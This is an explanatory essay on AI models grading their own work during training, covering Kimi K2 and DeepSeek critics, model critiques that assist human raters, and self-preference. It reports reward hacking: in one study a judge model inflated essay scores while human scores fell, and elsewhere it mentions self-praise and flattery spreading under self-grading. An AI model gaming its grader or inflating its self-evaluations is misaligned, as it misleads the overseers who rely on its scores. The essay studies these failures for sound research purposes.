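The answer that the model already rated more likely becomes even more likely, which helps only on questions where that answer was already correct. Rewarding the majority answer has the same limitation. A written assessment can do better if it draws on information that the model had but didn't use when writing the answer, but it can't supply information that the model lacks.

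### Anchoring the grader to checkable tasks

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to bring in outside information when it trained Kimi K2 in 2025. For tasks such as creative writing, the model writes several answers, then ranks them by comparing pairs. Moonshot first used existing preference data to teach the model to judge.

The critic applies general standards, such as clarity and the absence of flattery, and rubrics that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular instructions. Two more rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good. The second rule should block the self-praise that spread easily in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

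During training, the developers keep updating the critic on the policy's latest answers to questions with checkable results. If the critic scores a wrong solution above a right one, the answer key can expose the mistake even if the critic assigns high confidence to its judgment.

Moonshot hopes that a critic that improves on checkable tasks will also get better at judging stories and advice. Yue and Vance's results give some reason to doubt this, because training on one set of facts did little for unrelated ones. Judging may be a more general skill than recalling facts, but developers could test that only by training the same model without the updates from checkable tasks and comparing the two. Training on checkable tasks also can't correct a bad standard for judging other work. Moonshot's developers warn that their rubrics may favour confident answers where caution is appropriate, because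 the rubrics penalise disclaimers and reward a single clear recommendation.

Self-grading has since spread to larger systems. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot now uses language models to grade coding and search tasks as well as chat, in addition to using checkable rewards. It uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't overfit to one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more complete change, in which DeepSeek dropped its separate reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade as well as to answer. The developers report robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. A year earlier, they had used preference-based rewards only briefly in training DeepSeek-R1 because they feared reward hacking.

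Benchmark scores for these models can't show how much self-grading contributed, because so much else about their training also changed. A smaller experiment in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) gives better evidence. A policy with 4 billion parameters worked through each task in subtasks, each with its own rubric. The experiment varied whether the policy or Kimi, a leading external model, wrote the rubrics, and which of the two scored the work. The final measure was the policy's success rate on the tasks, which didn't depend on a judge's preferences.

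| Rubrics written by | Work scored by | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | Policy | 71.4% |
| Policy | Policy | 72.3% |
| Kimi | Kimi | 73.1% |
| Policy, after training to write rubrics | Policy | 74.8% |

Without special training, the small policy graded its own work almost as usefully as Kimi did. It became more useful than Kimi after learning to write rubrics that separated verified successes from failures. Rewarding rubrics merely for spreading out the scores made the results worse. This qualifies Razin and colleagues' finding about variance, since the spread has to reflect differences in quality.

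All four results are within 3.5 points of one another, so I wouldn't read much into their exact order.

 The best result also depended on verified outcomes, which stories and advice don't have.

Letting a model write its own rubric creates a further loophole, because it can choose criteria that almost any answer would meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) acknowledges this risk and bases its reward on how well the answer meets both the model's own rubric and a reference rubric.

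### Critiques as help for human raters

A model's critiques can also help people to grade. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people model-written critiques of summaries, which helped them find more flaws in about the same time. Most of the flaws they reported drew on the critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found a greater number of serious flaws.

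Raters who read the model's critiques also gave the answers lower ratings. That is appropriate if the flaws were real, but a list of complaints could lower anyone's opinion of a text. The model had learned to write critiques from the same group of people, so its critiques partly reflected their own standards.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could write answers, tell good answers from bad ones and describe the faults. Their measurements suggest that even large models can detect some faults that they don't mention. A developer who relies on written critiques may therefore miss faults that a plain score would reflect.

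McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code, including code with bugs that people had deliberately inserted (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

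But the models also invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer, since the people filtered out some of the false alarms. This is good evidence for giving human raters a model's critiques, and it weakens the case for removing the raters. More recent models still miss faults, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in *Reasoning Jury*.

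### When the score rises and the essay doesn't

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested what happens when a model repeatedly follows its own advice. They used GPT-3.5 as both judge and author to revise 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Three people then scored each version using the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

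The judge and human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. No parameters changed, so this kind of reward hacking doesn't require training.

Pan and colleagues suggest that judge and author exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. Their control experiment makes this doubtful as a full explanation. They had GPT-3.5 score each version separately, with no record of the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones even though it had the same blind spots as the first judge.

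The judge inflated its scores when it and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it inflated them more after three rounds than after one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores was no longer statistically significant. A judge that has read its own advice may give credit for following it, whether or not the essay improved. Pan and colleagues never paired an author with a different model as judge, so a judge from another company might have inflated its scores just as much.

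GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human raters scored its later essays higher. Both models are now old, and repeating the experiment with newer ones would be cheap. Until then, grading each answer in a fresh context is the obvious precaution, and most training setups already do this. It is harder for an agent that checks its work partway through a long task.

### Self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those of other models and people more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own text, self-preference changed roughly in line with recognition. Fine-tuning a model to recognise its summaries shouldn't make them any better,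 so this is evidence that recognition itself contributes to the preference.

Some self-preference is justified, however. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a rival answers 60%, independently of each other. On 32% of the questions only the model is right, and on 12% only the rival is. A perfect judge would therefore prefer the model's answer in 73% of the cases where one answer is right and the other wrong. If the model were the judge and chose its own answers that often, it might look biased without being so. Researchers need human ratings or an answer key to measure how much of a preference is undeserved.

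Self-preference also matters less in training than in a contest between models. In GRPO, every answer in a group usually comes from the policy, so self-preference that raises all their scores equally cancels out. It does harm only if it is stronger for some of the policy's answers than for others, such as those most typical of its style. Training would then make the policy's writing more uniform, much as rewarding its most probable answers does.

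### Shared mistakes

A more serious problem is that a model may make the same mistake in grading an answer that it made in writing it. Suppose the policy gets 10% of questions wrong. If the grader misses 10% of those wrong answers, for reasons unrelated to why the policy got them wrong, it accepts wrong answers on 1% of questions. A grader that shares every misconception behind the policy's mistakes accepts wrong answers on 10% of questions.

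Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safety measures in general. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail at once in one of ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases when their failures coincide.

Using a different model as the grader reduces the problem only if its mistakes differ from the policy's. In Yue and Vance's study, judges from different companies often rejected the same correct answers. A self-grader presumably shares more mistakes with the policy than an outside judge does, but how many more has to be measured and probably varies by subject.

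### A test with blind human raters

The closest evidence from human raters comes from Lee and colleagues' work on helpful dialogue. A policy graded by its own starting model did about as well against the baseline as one trained with a much larger model's labels. But the two methods also differed in whether they used a reward model, and the self-grader stayed fixed while the policy trained.

A better experiment would start four runs from the same model, with the same prompts and number of steps. In the first, the policy would grade its own work, so the grader would change as the policy trained. In the second, a frozen copy of the starting model would grade. The third would use a grader from a different company that agrees with people about as often as the starting model does on a fixed test. The fourth would repeat the first but also update the grader on checkable tasks, as Moonshot does.

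People who don't know which run produced which answer would then compare the answers, including pairs of similar length. About 800 comparisons between two runs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45%. Each grader should also rescore a fixed set of old answers throughout training, because a self-grader's average score can rise just from it becoming more lenient.

If the changing self-grader beat the frozen copy, that would support Yuan and colleagues' claim that a grader benefits from improving with the policy. If the outside judge beat the frozen copy, the likely reason would be that the frozen copy shares the mistakes of the model it grades. The fourth run would test whether answer keys for mathematics and code help a model judge its own stories and advice. DeepSeek and Moonshot now have their models do this kind of judging with few human labels.
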